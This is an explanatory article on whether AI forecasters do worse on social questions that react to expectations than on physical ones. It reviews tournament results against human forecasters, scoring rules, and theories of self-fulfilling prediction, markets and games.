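# Do language model forecasters do worse on social questions that react to expectations than on physical ones?

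## What is an AI forecaster, and how good are the best ones?

An AI forecaster is a language model, usually with search tools and a set procedure, that gives probabilities for future events. For example, it might give a 35% chance that a ceasefire will hold until the end of the month. Once the date has passed, anyone can compare the forecast with what happened. Researchers have tested human forecasters this way in tournaments since the early 2010s, and found a small group with a record of exceptional accuracy, known as superforecasters. In 2024, the best language models did about as well as the general public. By the summer of 2026, the best AI forecasters were roughly level with superforecasters on several public tests.

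"Roughly level" is an average over very different kinds of question. In non-reacting questions, expectations don't affect the outcome, as with tomorrow's temperature. In reflexive questions, the outcome depends on people who respond to expectations about it, as traders do with a share price. In strategic questions, the outcome depends on people who respond to each other's moves, as in a war or a trade negotiation. A forecaster could be excellent on the weather and poor on wars and still have a good average. No published study seems to have set out to test directly whether language models have this weakness, and whether they have it more than human experts do. The evidence comes from results gathered for other purposes, and a fall in accuracy on one kind of question can only be interpreted alongside the models' overall standing.

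### From question to probability

A forecasting question has an exact wording, a deadline and rules, set in advance, for deciding the answer. The question "resolves" when its answer is decided. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform that runs one of the two main live tests of AI forecasters, uses three formats. A binary question resolves Yes or No. On a numeric question, forecasters spread probability over a range of values, such as possible average US petrol prices for April 2026 (the actual average was $4.103 a gallon). A multiple-choice question offers a few options, such as possible ranks for March 2026 among the warmest Marches on record (the correct option was "second or third").

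One yes-or-no question in Metaculus's Spring 2026 tournament was whether the AI company Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1. The US government can give this label to a supplier it considers a security hazard. Metaculus published the short procedure that its in-house bots follow.

The bot first sends the question to a news service, which returns a summary of recent coverage. The language model then gets a prompt of about thirty lines containing the question, some background, the resolution rules, the news summary and today's date. The model has to write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, a scenario that ends in No, and a scenario that ends in Yes. For the Anthropic question, the No scenario might be a court order or a settlement that lifts the label, and the Yes scenario a dispute that continues past the date. The prompt also includes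 the common forecasting advice that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome", because the world mostly changes slowly. The model ends its answer with a probability.

The bot runs this prompt five times and combines the results, because the same model can give a different answer each time. Suppose the five runs gave 55%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 85%. If the bot takes the median, it submits 70%. The question resolved Yes.

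Stronger systems add steps to the same basic process. The system from Cassi AI, a forecasting company, breaks the question into sub-questions, writes search queries for each, and filters the results for relevance and recency. It then collects forecasts from several models and has another model read all their reasoning before giving a final forecast. GreeneiBot2, which won the Spring 2026 bot tournament, runs several research services in parallel and takes screenshots of the web pages that will be used to resolve the question.

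This machinery used to add little. In the second quarter of 2025, the best of Metaculus's plain single-prompt bots came 2nd out of 96. The best one came 14th out of 134 in autumn 2025 and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. The underlying model and its thinking time also matter. Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight did better at the higher one. The choice of search service made no clear difference.

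### Scoring a forecast

The commonest measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0. Forecasters average it over many questions, and lower is better. For the 70% forecast:

- If the question resolves Yes: (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09
- If the question resolves No: (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49

A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ForecastBench*, the paper that introduced the other main live test, that the score is strictly proper. This means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating their real belief.

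Squared probabilities are hard to read, and so Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − the square root of the Brier score). Here higher is better: 50 corresponds to always saying 50%, and 100 to perfect foresight. Suppose the same forecaster also gave 20% to something that did not happen, for a Brier score of 0.04:

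- Average Brier score: (0.09 + 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.065
- Brier Index: 100 × (1 − √0.065) = 74.5

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the square root stops the index from being a proper scoring rule. On a single question, someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect an index of 58 by saying so, but 70 by claiming to be certain. The institute, which developed both the index and ForecastBench, acknowledged the error and explained that it doesn't affect the rankings. A lower average Brier score always gives a higher index.

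Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. It takes a pile of forecasts to measure. Say a forecaster has answered 70% to twenty different questions:

- 14 resolve Yes: 14 ÷ 20 = 70%, well calibrated
- 10 resolve Yes: 10 ÷ 20 = 50%, overconfident by 20 percentage points

A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing almost nothing about the individual questions. In the Spring 2026 Metaculus tournament, 33% of binary questions resolved Yes. Someone who knew that base rate (the share of comparable questions that resolve Yes) in advance and answered 33% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but with a Brier score of 0.22 and a Brier Index of 53, hardly better than answering 50% every time. Skill scores measure how much a forecaster improves on a simple reference forecast like this one.

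Metaculus compares two forecasters directly with a head-to-head score. For a binary question it is 100 times the natural logarithm of one forecaster's probability for what actually happened, divided by the other's. With the bot at 70% and a professional at 80%:

- If the question resolves Yes: 100 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80) = −13.4 for the bot
- If the question resolves No: 100 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = +40.5 for the bot

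A score of zero means the two did equally well. Because the score is logarithmic, it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A bot that forecasts 2% when the professional forecasts 10% loses 161 points if the event happens, which is enough to cancel many small gains.

### FutureEval: a team of bots against ten professionals

Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) consists of a leaderboard of models that all get the same fixed prompt, seasonal tournaments for bots that outside developers build, and human baselines. For the human baselines, ten Pro Forecasters answer a random subset of the bots' questions each season. Metaculus picks these forecasters for their track record on the platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

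In Spring 2026 there were 297 scored questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. They had three days for each question, could see each other's forecasts and could argue in the comments. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts or comments, so they could not simply copy them. They answered in the last hour and a half before a question closed, which gave them slightly fresher news. To form the bot team, Metaculus ranked all the bots on the questions that the professionals did not answer and took the top ten, so that no bot could get onto the team through luck on the questions used to compare the two teams. For a binary question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

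| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.6 to 6.1 |

The Summer 2026 score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The score's interval is back-calculated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports for the gap.

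A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave about 18% less probability to what happened than the professionals did (e to the power −0.2 is 0.82). At −1.25, the shortfall is about 1%. The bots showed no clear progress against the professionals for four seasons. Most of the gap then disappeared sometime between mid-2025 and early 2026, when the two teams did not compete against each other. The change from spring to summer is far too small to count as a further gain, and the summer interval is wide enough to fit a true gap of five or six points in either direction.

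The professionals led the bots by more in individual scores than in team scores. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four still did. The professionals' team also forecast better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots finished nearly level because many of their wins were larger than their losses. Adding more bots to a team did not help. Teams of two to ten bots scored about −2 in spring, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08 in summer.

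The spring bot team scored −2.51 on the 63 binary questions, −5.02 on the 9 multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on the numeric ones, the only format where it came out ahead. A year earlier it had been behind on all three, with −14.8, −32.9 and −23.2. The numeric questions included petrol prices and probably many other quantities that depend on people, so the numeric result is not clear evidence of strength on physical questions. The samples are also small, and Metaculus advises against putting much weight on the differences between formats. The platform rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the allowed range, so the worst numeric errors are never scored. The human forecasters' interface blocks the same errors.

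### ForecastBench and the July 2026 parity finding

ForecastBench is much larger and mostly automatic. Every two weeks the Forecasting Research Institute releases a new set of questions about events that have not happened yet, and entrants have 24 hours to answer. Epoch AI notes that a model cannot have learned the answers in training if nobody knows them. A backtest, in which a model "forecasts" past events from old documents, can never fully rule that out.

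The benchmark has market questions and dataset questions. Market questions come from four prediction markets and forecasting platforms (Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative). A program generates dataset questions by filling in a template from a regularly updated data series. A typical one is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. The series come from ACLED (a database of conflicts and protests), the economic databases FRED and DBnomics, Yahoo! Finance and Wikipedia. In the original design of Karger and colleagues, each dataset question has eight deadlines, from a week to ten years ahead. Market questions can take a long time to resolve, and until they do, the benchmark scores a forecast by its squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast on the platform. These interim scores favor entrants that stay near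 the crowd, so they can't show whether any entrant beats the market price.

The division between dataset and market questions is different from the one between social and physical questions. Share prices and protest counts are dataset questions, though both depend on people who react to expectations. Whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record was a market question, but trading could not affect the answer.

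Members of the public and superforecasters answered 200 of the questions in 2024. The superforecasters clearly beat the best language model (p < 0.001), while models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo did about as well as the median member of the public. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, called the gap modest. The best model was then GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101. When the Brier Index was introduced in March 2026, superforecasters led the best AI systems by 70.6 to 67.9. The gap was wider on market questions alone, where Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported 80.3 for the superforecasters and 75.8 for the nearest AI entrant.

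AI systems first matched the superforecasters on dataset questions, in May 2026. In July, Cassi's system became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* suggests that dataset questions came first because they reward looking up many numbers and establishing base rates, which suits language models, while market questions often call for judgement about one-off events. This explanation is plausible, but the institute did not test it.

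The claim of parity rests on a significance test that found no significant difference. Cassi's overall score had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, which means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. None of these results proves equality, and with p-values around 0.15, it would not be very surprising if the superforecasters were in fact more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute says the overlapping intervals fit parity better than they fit an AI lead. The case for parity is stronger on dataset questions, where 17 entries rank above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which counts only those questions.

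### How old is the human baseline?

The superforecasters on the leaderboard made their forecasts in July 2024. They have not answered any of the questions that the 2026 systems faced, so comparing the two groups relies on a statistical extrapolation. The institute lists this among its caveats and says the extrapolation gets less reliable with time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* treats this as close to disqualifying. The company organises superforecasters and sells their forecasts, so it has a stake in the answer, but its objections are specific. The 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally do both discussion and updating. The company points to randomised trials from the Good Judgment Project in which teams consistently beat individuals. It also objects that a sports database or a climate record can settle some of the questions,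 such as the one about the warmest July and a market question on whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. It says decision-makers bring harder problems, with little data and no precedent.

The objection to the baseline seems right to the extent that ForecastBench alone cannot show that a 2026 system would beat a 2026 team of superforecasters. FutureEval avoids most of this problem because its professionals are fresh every season, answer the same questions as the bots in the same week, and talk to each other. Good Judgment cited Metaculus to support its case because the professionals had led every season "by a large margin", which was true up to mid-2025. Wilson (2026), *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, published on 2 September, reports a close result for Spring 2026, which removes most of that support. The objection to the questions remains, because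 FutureEval's all resolve within a few months, and an expert team may have more of an edge over longer periods or on less clear-cut problems.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would settle the argument about age but not the one about teamwork. No results had appeared by early December.

Open competitions are a third, noisier source of evidence. In the Metaculus Cup, humans and bots answer about fifty questions a season on topics such as the Nepali elections or a US attack on Iran. Humans took the first two places in the Spring 2026 Cup, and a system from the forecasting start-up Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* called that a statistical dead heat, given how much luck fifty questions involve. Partway through the Summer Cup, on 20 August, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of two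 humans on 621 and 588, and bots held five of the top ten places. The final order may have been different. By November Alexander, who writes the blog, was more definite. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) counts the Cup and ForecastBench as cases where AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans, at least on traditional questions.

The August standings come from *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with Preseen, so he is not a neutral observer. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions in particular. He now thinks this was probably true at the time, but that the models have since come close to the best humans.

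## Why might events that react to expectations be harder to predict?

De Neufville's view that language models used to trail on social and political questions fits an old worry in the social sciences, that predictions about people can change what happens. The sociologist Robert Merton observed in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) that a rumour that a bank is insolvent can ruin the bank, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit.

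Events that react to expectations might be harder to predict for at least four reasons. People may react to the published forecast itself. Market prices may already reflect whatever the forecaster knows. Opponents may try to be unpredictable. People may also learn a past pattern and end it by acting on it. Any of these could make an event hard to predict, but a language model wouldn't necessarily do worse on it than a human expert.

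### People who react to the forecast

In Merton's fictional example, the Last National Bank is flourishing in 1932 and could turn a large part of its assets into cash. One Wednesday its president notices two dozen factory workers queuing at the counters, though their payday is Saturday. A rumour has spread that the bank is insolvent. The queue alarms other depositors, who join it, and by the end of Thursday the bank has failed. No bank keeps enough cash to pay every depositor at once, so anyone who expects the others to withdraw has a good reason to withdraw first.

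Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads to behaviour that "makes the originally false conception come true". He thought wars could start this way too. When two governments believe war is inevitable, each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and their stockpiles grow until war breaks out. In a footnote he mentioned the reverse case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so much that it fails. For example, a widely heard forecast of a traffic jam can prevent the jam by leading drivers to avoid the road. Later writers kept rediscovering the idea, and *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, lists some of their names for it, including the philosopher Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect".

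Self-fulfilling forecasts also complicate scoring, because a score alone can't separate knowledge of an event from influence over it. Whoever started the rumour about the bank would have an excellent Brier score for predicting its failure, and could cite that failure as proof of having been right all along, which Merton called a "reign of error".

Economists worried more about self-defeating forecasts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the debate to a 1928 thesis by Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. For example, if farmers read that the price of wheat will be high, they plant more wheat, and the price falls.

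### A forecast that allows for its own effect

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered Morgenstern in a paper on the price of a commodity, and Herbert Simon answered him in a paper on election polls. Both papers start from the idea that a forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast can include that reaction in it.

Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast p of a candidate's share of the vote. Some voters like to back a winner, so the candidate's actual share is 0.40 + 0.25p:

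- Forecast 45%: 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 51.25%
- Forecast 60%: 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 55%
- Forecast 53.3%: 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.533 = 53.3%

Suppose a candidate's vote share equals 40% plus a quarter of the share a pollster forecasts. If the pollster forecasts 45%, the candidate gets 51.25%, so the forecast of defeat helps cause a victory. The only forecast that comes true is 53.3%, found by setting the forecast equal to the result: p = 0.40 + 0.25p, so 0.75p = 0.40 and p ≈ 0.533. Mathematicians call this a fixed point because forecasting that value produces the same value.

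The general argument needs only a picture. Draw a square with the forecast along the bottom and the result up the side, both from 0% to 100%, and draw the diagonal on which they are equal. At a forecast of 0% the result can't be below the diagonal, and at 100% it can't be above it. If the curve between those ends has no jumps, it has to touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast is correct. Grunberg and Modigliani and Simon used a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, which extends this to many variables at once. According to Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, their two conditions are that the quantities are bounded and that the relations between them are continuous. (Real votes come in whole numbers, so the curve does have tiny jumps, but in a large electorate they hardly matter.)

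A correct forecast may exist even if no one can find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster in this model has to know the whole reaction curve, including how far people will believe the forecast. If only half of the voters in the example trusted the pollster, the curve and its fixed point would both be different. In the economist Kurt Rothschild's later extension to farm prices, a slightly wrong public forecast keeps the price from ever settling.

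A forecaster who doesn't know the curve might still reach an accurate forecast by trial and error. If the pollster publishes 45%, sees a result of 51.25%, and keeps publishing the latest result as the next forecast, the results run 51.25%, 52.8%, 53.2%, and so on towards 53.3%. Each round cuts the error to a quarter of its previous size. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) built a theory of machine learning on this idea in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction "performative" if it influences what it predicts, as when a bank's credit score affects the interest rate and so the chance that the borrower defaults. Engineers usually respond to such shifts by retraining the model on the new data. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when repeated retraining settles at a "performatively stable" point, where the predictions match the outcomes they bring about.

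Retraining settles only if people do not react too strongly. Suppose that voters move towards the candidate who is forecast to lose, so that a forecast of p near the middle of the range produces a result of 1.25 − 1.5p. The fixed point is 50%. A pollster who starts at 52% and always publishes the last result gets 47%, then 54.5%, then 43.25%, moving further from 50% each time. In this case, smaller steps solve the problem. If the pollster moves only halfway towards each new result, the forecasts go from 52% to 49.5% to 50.1%. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a similar method that slows retraining to prevent large jumps.

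*How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* reports a survey experiment in which people became more likely to vote for a party when they learned that it was gaining in the polls. The experiment found no sign of sympathy for the underdog. But *Are Polls and Probabilities Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* calls the evidence on such bandwagon effects surprisingly limited. A slope as steep as 0.25 is only an illustration.

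### When no published probability is accurate

The fixed-point argument fails if the curve has a jump. Suppose a regulator guarantees all deposits whenever a respected forecaster puts the chance of a bank run at 50% or more, and the guarantee cuts that chance from 90% to 10%. No published forecast can then be accurate, because any forecast of 50% or more is too high and any lower forecast is too low. The best expected Brier score the forecaster can get is 0.25, by publishing 50%. Someone who knew nothing about banks would get the same score by answering 50%.

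Perdomo shows that a forecaster can always achieve calibration by choosing between forecasts at random, however abruptly people react. In the bank example, the forecaster would publish 50% half of the time and 49.9% the other half. Runs then happen 50% of the time on average, which matches the average forecast almost exactly. But the Brier score is still about 0.25, so the calibrated forecasts give depositors almost no information. Learning such a rule also takes many rounds of forecasting. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many. Forecasters can get enough rounds by predicting outcomes for school pupils or loan applicants, but wars are generally too rare.

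In Perdomo's example, a calibrated forecaster can score much worse than a miscalibrated one. The chance of the event is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it when the forecast is higher. A forecaster who randomly mixes forecasts around 50% is calibrated and has a Brier score of about 0.25. Always announcing 0% is slightly wrong, but it makes the event happen only 1% of the time, which gives a Brier score of 0.01. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes similar cases, in which retraining leads to a stable forecast with the worst available score. A forecaster with this much influence can improve its score by steering events rather than by predicting them better.

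In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) continued Grunberg and Modigliani's work with a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

Most of this hardly matters for the public tests of AI forecasters, because nearly all the forecasters in them are bystanders whose predictions don't affect the outcome. The Metaculus bot that gave a probability for Anthropic's supply chain designation, for example, presumably had no effect on the US government. In the bank example, only the forecaster whose number the regulator reads faces this problem. A bystander who knows the rule can wait for the published figure, privately forecast 10% or 90%, and get a Brier score of 0.09. But Grunberg and Modigliani concluded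 that the main difficulty in the social sciences lies in private prediction, where nobody hears the forecast. The private forecaster still has to work out how people will react to the news, to prices and to each other.

### Prices that already contain the news

Suppose a share trades at $100 and a public report makes it clear that the share will be worth $110 next week. Nobody who has read the report would sell at $100, so buyers bid the price up to about $110 the same day. The report was right, but by the evening it no longer helps anyone predict the next move. That move depends on news that nobody has yet, which could push the price either way.

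Prices also reveal private information. The economics blog Uneasy Money describes economist Roy Radner's account, in which traders who see an unexpected price infer that somebody knows more than they do and revise their own expectations. In a well-known case from 1954, Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, tried to identify the secret metal in the new hydrogen bomb by comparing the share prices of companies that produced the candidate metals. One lithium producer's share price had soared, and the bomb did contain lithium.

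A forecaster can therefore know a great deal and still have no advantage. How much this matters varies among reflexive questions, depending on their wording. "Will the share close higher tomorrow than today?" is close to a coin flip for everybody, while the answer to "Will the share lose less than half its value by Friday?" is almost always Yes.

The investor George Soros (2014) argues in *Fallibility, Reflexivity and the Human Uncertainty Principle* that markets "may just as easily tend away from a putative equilibrium as toward it". People understand markets imperfectly, which he calls fallibility, and they change markets by acting on that imperfect understanding, which he calls reflexivity. He considers the resulting uncertainty inherent in human affairs, and he accuses economists of trying to remove it so that their laws would resemble Newton's. Soros counts the economist John Maynard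 Keynes among his forerunners. Keynes compared investors to entrants in a newspaper beauty contest, who win by picking the faces that the other entrants will pick, whatever they think of the faces.

Soros's disagreement with the standard view of markets matters for AI forecasters, though he concedes that his critics are partly right to say he is stating the obvious. On the standard view, prices reflect everything anyone could know, so no forecaster has an edge and a model is at a disadvantage only if it ignores the price. But if a shared misunderstanding can make prices wrong, as Soros argues, a person with a good feel for the crowd might notice sooner than a model, or the model might notice first. Direct tests are needed to show whether models can beat the market price.

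### Opponents who try to be unpredictable

Morgenstern's favourite example came from a Sherlock Holmes story. As Futility Closet's *A Game Afoot* (2018) retells it, Holmes is fleeing London by train, pursued by his enemy Moriarty. Holmes wants to reach Dover and escape to the continent, but he could also get off at Canterbury, the only stop on the way. If both men get off at the same station, Holmes dies. If Holmes expects Moriarty to go to Dover, he should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can work this out and get off there too, and Holmes can work that out as well. Morgenstern concluded that even perfect reasoning would never end.

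In 1944 he and the mathematician John von Neumann found a way out. They gave each result a value for Moriarty: 100 if he catches Holmes at either station, 0 if Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover, and −50 if Holmes gets away to the continent. Each man then chooses at random, with chances that leave the other nothing to exploit. Say Moriarty goes to Dover with probability m:

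- If Holmes goes to Dover, Moriarty can expect 100m − 50(1 − m)
- If Holmes gets off at Canterbury, Moriarty can expect 100(1 − m)

The two are equal at m = 0.6. By the same calculation, Holmes goes to Canterbury with probability 0.6. Moriarty then catches him 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.4 at Dover plus 0.4 × 0.6 at Canterbury).

Even an outside forecaster who understood all this perfectly would score badly, because the best forecast for "Will Moriarty catch Holmes?" is 48%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.2496.

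Matching pennies is a simpler game of the same kind. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If one player shows heads 60% of the time, an opponent who wants a match can always show heads and win 60% of the rounds. A player can avoid being exploited this way only by choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability. If both players do this, a forecaster who gives heads a probability of q has an expected Brier score of 0.5(1 − q)² + 0.5q², which equals 0.25 + (q − 0.5)². The best forecast is therefore 50%, and a forecast of 70% scores 0.04 worse on average.

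This limit holds only at equilibrium, when both players randomise correctly. Real generals and trade negotiators have habits, budgets and domestic critics, and can't choose their moves at random. When they depart from equilibrium, they become partly predictable to forecasters who understand them. Models and experts could therefore differ more in accuracy than they could when forecasting a perfectly played game.

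### Patterns that people learn

Forecasters usually start from what happened in similar cases before. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why this can fail. People make decisions by rules that suit their circumstances. When a government changes its policy, they change those rules, and a statistical relationship from the old period no longer holds. The textbook example is the Phillips curve, the observation that years of higher inflation tended to have lower unemployment. If a government tries to use it by allowing more inflation in return for more jobs, workers and firms soon expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices, so the extra jobs disappear but the inflation stays.

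Economists call this the Lucas critique. Lucas thought it mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasting, and he aimed it at the use of the same models to compare policies. A model can predict next quarter's inflation well while government policy stays the same, but be badly wrong about what a new policy would do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) on forecasts of advanced AI, makes the related point that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance.

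Language models could be especially prone to error on these events because they learn what usually happens next from old text. Retrieval gives them recent news, but they may still interpret it using patterns that people no longer follow. Human experts also rely on experience, and some keep using outdated patterns for years. The theory doesn't settle whether models or experts adapt faster, so that has to be tested.

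### Hard for everyone, or hard for models?

An event can be hard for every forecaster, or it can be harder for models than for the best alternative, which might be a superforecaster, a market price or a weather model. Only the second is a weakness of models. These invented Brier scores show how easily the two get mixed up:

| Question | Model | Best alternative | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it rain tomorrow? | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
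| Will the ceasefire hold? | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Will the share rise tomorrow? | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Measured by the gap, the model is equally far behind on rain and on the ceasefire, and is not behind on share prices. Someone who saw only the model's column would instead conclude that it is good at weather, mediocre at war and useless at share prices.

The four mechanisms differ a lot in whether they would put models at a disadvantage to experts. When prices have absorbed the news, or when opponents randomise correctly, models and experts face the same limit. Reactions to the forecast itself are a problem for any forecaster with an audience, human or machine. A gap specific to models would have to come from judging people, such as how a government will respond to a threat or whether traders have stopped believing a central bank. Experts may be better at this because they have met such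 people or done such jobs, though models may have the advantage because they have read far more accounts of them.

### The case that people are easier to predict than the weather

There is also a good argument that reacting to expectations makes events easier to predict, because many social arrangements make people predictable. Constitutions fix election dates years ahead. Treaties commit governments publicly, with some consequences for those that break them. Central banks publish guidance about future interest rates because they want people's expectations to be accurate.

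These arrangements work through expectations. Swedes drive on the right because they expect other Swedes to do the same. The question "Will Swedes still drive on the right next year?" therefore depends entirely on people who respond to each other, but a forecast of 99.9% is safe. Similarly, Merton's bank was stable for years because depositors believed its promises. Palacio-Vera separates "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. People who join a bank run are trackers, and drivers who avoid a traffic jam are hermits. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even where a correct private one was impossible, because people can coordinate on what was announced.

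Physical events can also be nearly impossible to predict, even though they don't react to expectations. The weather is chaotic, so small errors in today's measurements grow until a forecast for a particular day some weeks ahead is hardly better than the average for the season. Nobody can give the date of the next large earthquake in Tokyo.

The argument correctly distinguishes reacting to expectations from being hard to predict. It is a weaker guide to forecasting tests, because people mostly write questions about arrangements that are in doubt. Prediction markets often cover whether a ceasefire will last the month, but not settled conventions such as which side of the road Swedes drive on. Weather questions are less selected in this way, since templates can generate thousands of them from temperature records. A set of social questions may therefore look harder than a set of physical ones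 partly because of how people chose the questions.

### Four steps from temperatures to share prices

"Social" and "physical" are too coarse to separate these effects. A finer scale orders questions by how much the outcome depends on what people expect:

| Step | What happens between forecast and outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No reaction | Will tomorrow's high in Madrid be above 30°C? |
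| 2 | People act, but do not see the forecast | Will Denmark record more births this month than last? |
| 3 | People respond to each other | Will a ceasefire hold until the end of the month? |
| 4 | Expectations set the outcome | Will a share close higher on Friday? |

The order does not yet imply anything about difficulty, and some questions are hard to place in it. Protests in Niger belong at step 3 because protesters watch the police and each other, although a table of monthly counts makes them look like step 2. Petrol prices reflect taxes and refinery costs as well as expectations in the oil market.

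Several hypotheses about AI forecasters make different predictions along this scale:

| Hypothesis | Accuracy of all forecasters | Gap between models and the best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction makes events hard for everyone | Falls from step 1 to step 4 | Shows no widening |
| Models are poor at anticipating people | Could go either way | Widens from step 2 to step 3 |
| Data and rules matter more than reaction | Varies widely within each step | Depends on the records available, whatever the step |
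| Specialist forecasts decide the gap | Could go either way | Widest where a specialist forecast exists, such as a weather model at step 1 or a market price at step 4 |

More than one of these can be true. Events could become harder for everyone along the scale while models also fall further behind at step 3. The most informative comparison is between steps 2 and 3, among questions with similar deadlines, amounts of data and base rates, because the main difference is then whether people respond to each other. Step 4 is a poor test of whether models understand people. Where the best possible Brier score is close to 0.25, a forecaster with no insight can do about as well as the best expert by saying 50%, and a model falls behind mainly by being overconfident.

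## How can accuracy be compared between different kinds of question?

Suppose a model has a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.08 on questions about rare diplomatic events and 0.22 on questions about whether share prices will rise. Nearly all of the difference comes from how often the answer to each kind of question is Yes. After allowing for that, the model is about equally good at both.

### Allowing for the base rate

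A forecaster who knows only the base rate b can answer b every time. A share b of the questions resolve Yes, with a Brier score of (1 − b)² each, and the rest resolve No, with a score of b² each. The average score is b(1 − b)² + (1 − b)b², which simplifies to b(1 − b). This is 0.09 at a base rate of 10% and 0.25 at 50%.

With this forecast as the reference, the skill score equals 1 minus the forecaster's Brier score divided by the reference's, so zero means no improvement and 1 means perfect foresight. If 10% of the diplomatic questions and half of the price questions resolve Yes:

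- Diplomatic events: 1 − (0.08 ÷ 0.09) = 0.11
- Share prices: 1 − (0.22 ÷ 0.25) = 0.12

Averaging scores over a mixed set of questions can hide how well a forecaster does on each kind. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a test with 50 even-odds questions and 50 questions about events that happen 5% of the time. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but answers 50% on every even-odds question, for an average Brier score of 0.125 (lower is better). Another gives the 5% base rate for every rare event but scores 0.15 on the even-odds questions, and averages about 0.10. The second ranks higher, though a foreign ministry worried about coups would much prefer the first.

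A base rate also has to come from questions of the same type. Suppose half of a set of political questions ask whether a government will fall this month (5% do) and half ask whether a minister will still be in office at the end of it (95% are). The base rate for the whole set is 50%, so the reference forecast has a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who answers 5% to every question about governments and 95% to every question about ministers scores 0.0475, for a skill score of 0.81, without knowing anything about any particular government. Against the base rate for each type, the same forecaster's skill score is zero. Merkle and Hartman (2018) similarly explain in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that the usual ways of splitting a Brier score into calibration and other components suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain,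 and are hard to apply to tournaments that mix topics and deadlines.

Skill scores are also unreliable for small groups of rare events, because analysts usually calculate the base rate from the outcomes themselves. In 20 questions with a true rate of 10%, one Yes gives a reference score of 0.0475 and four give 0.16. Both results are quite likely, so the skill score can vary widely by chance.

### Choosing the reference forecast

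The base rate is only one possible reference. Here is the same invented model on temperature questions, measured against two others:

| Reference forecast | Reference's Brier score | Model's Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the time of year | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Weather model | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.25 |

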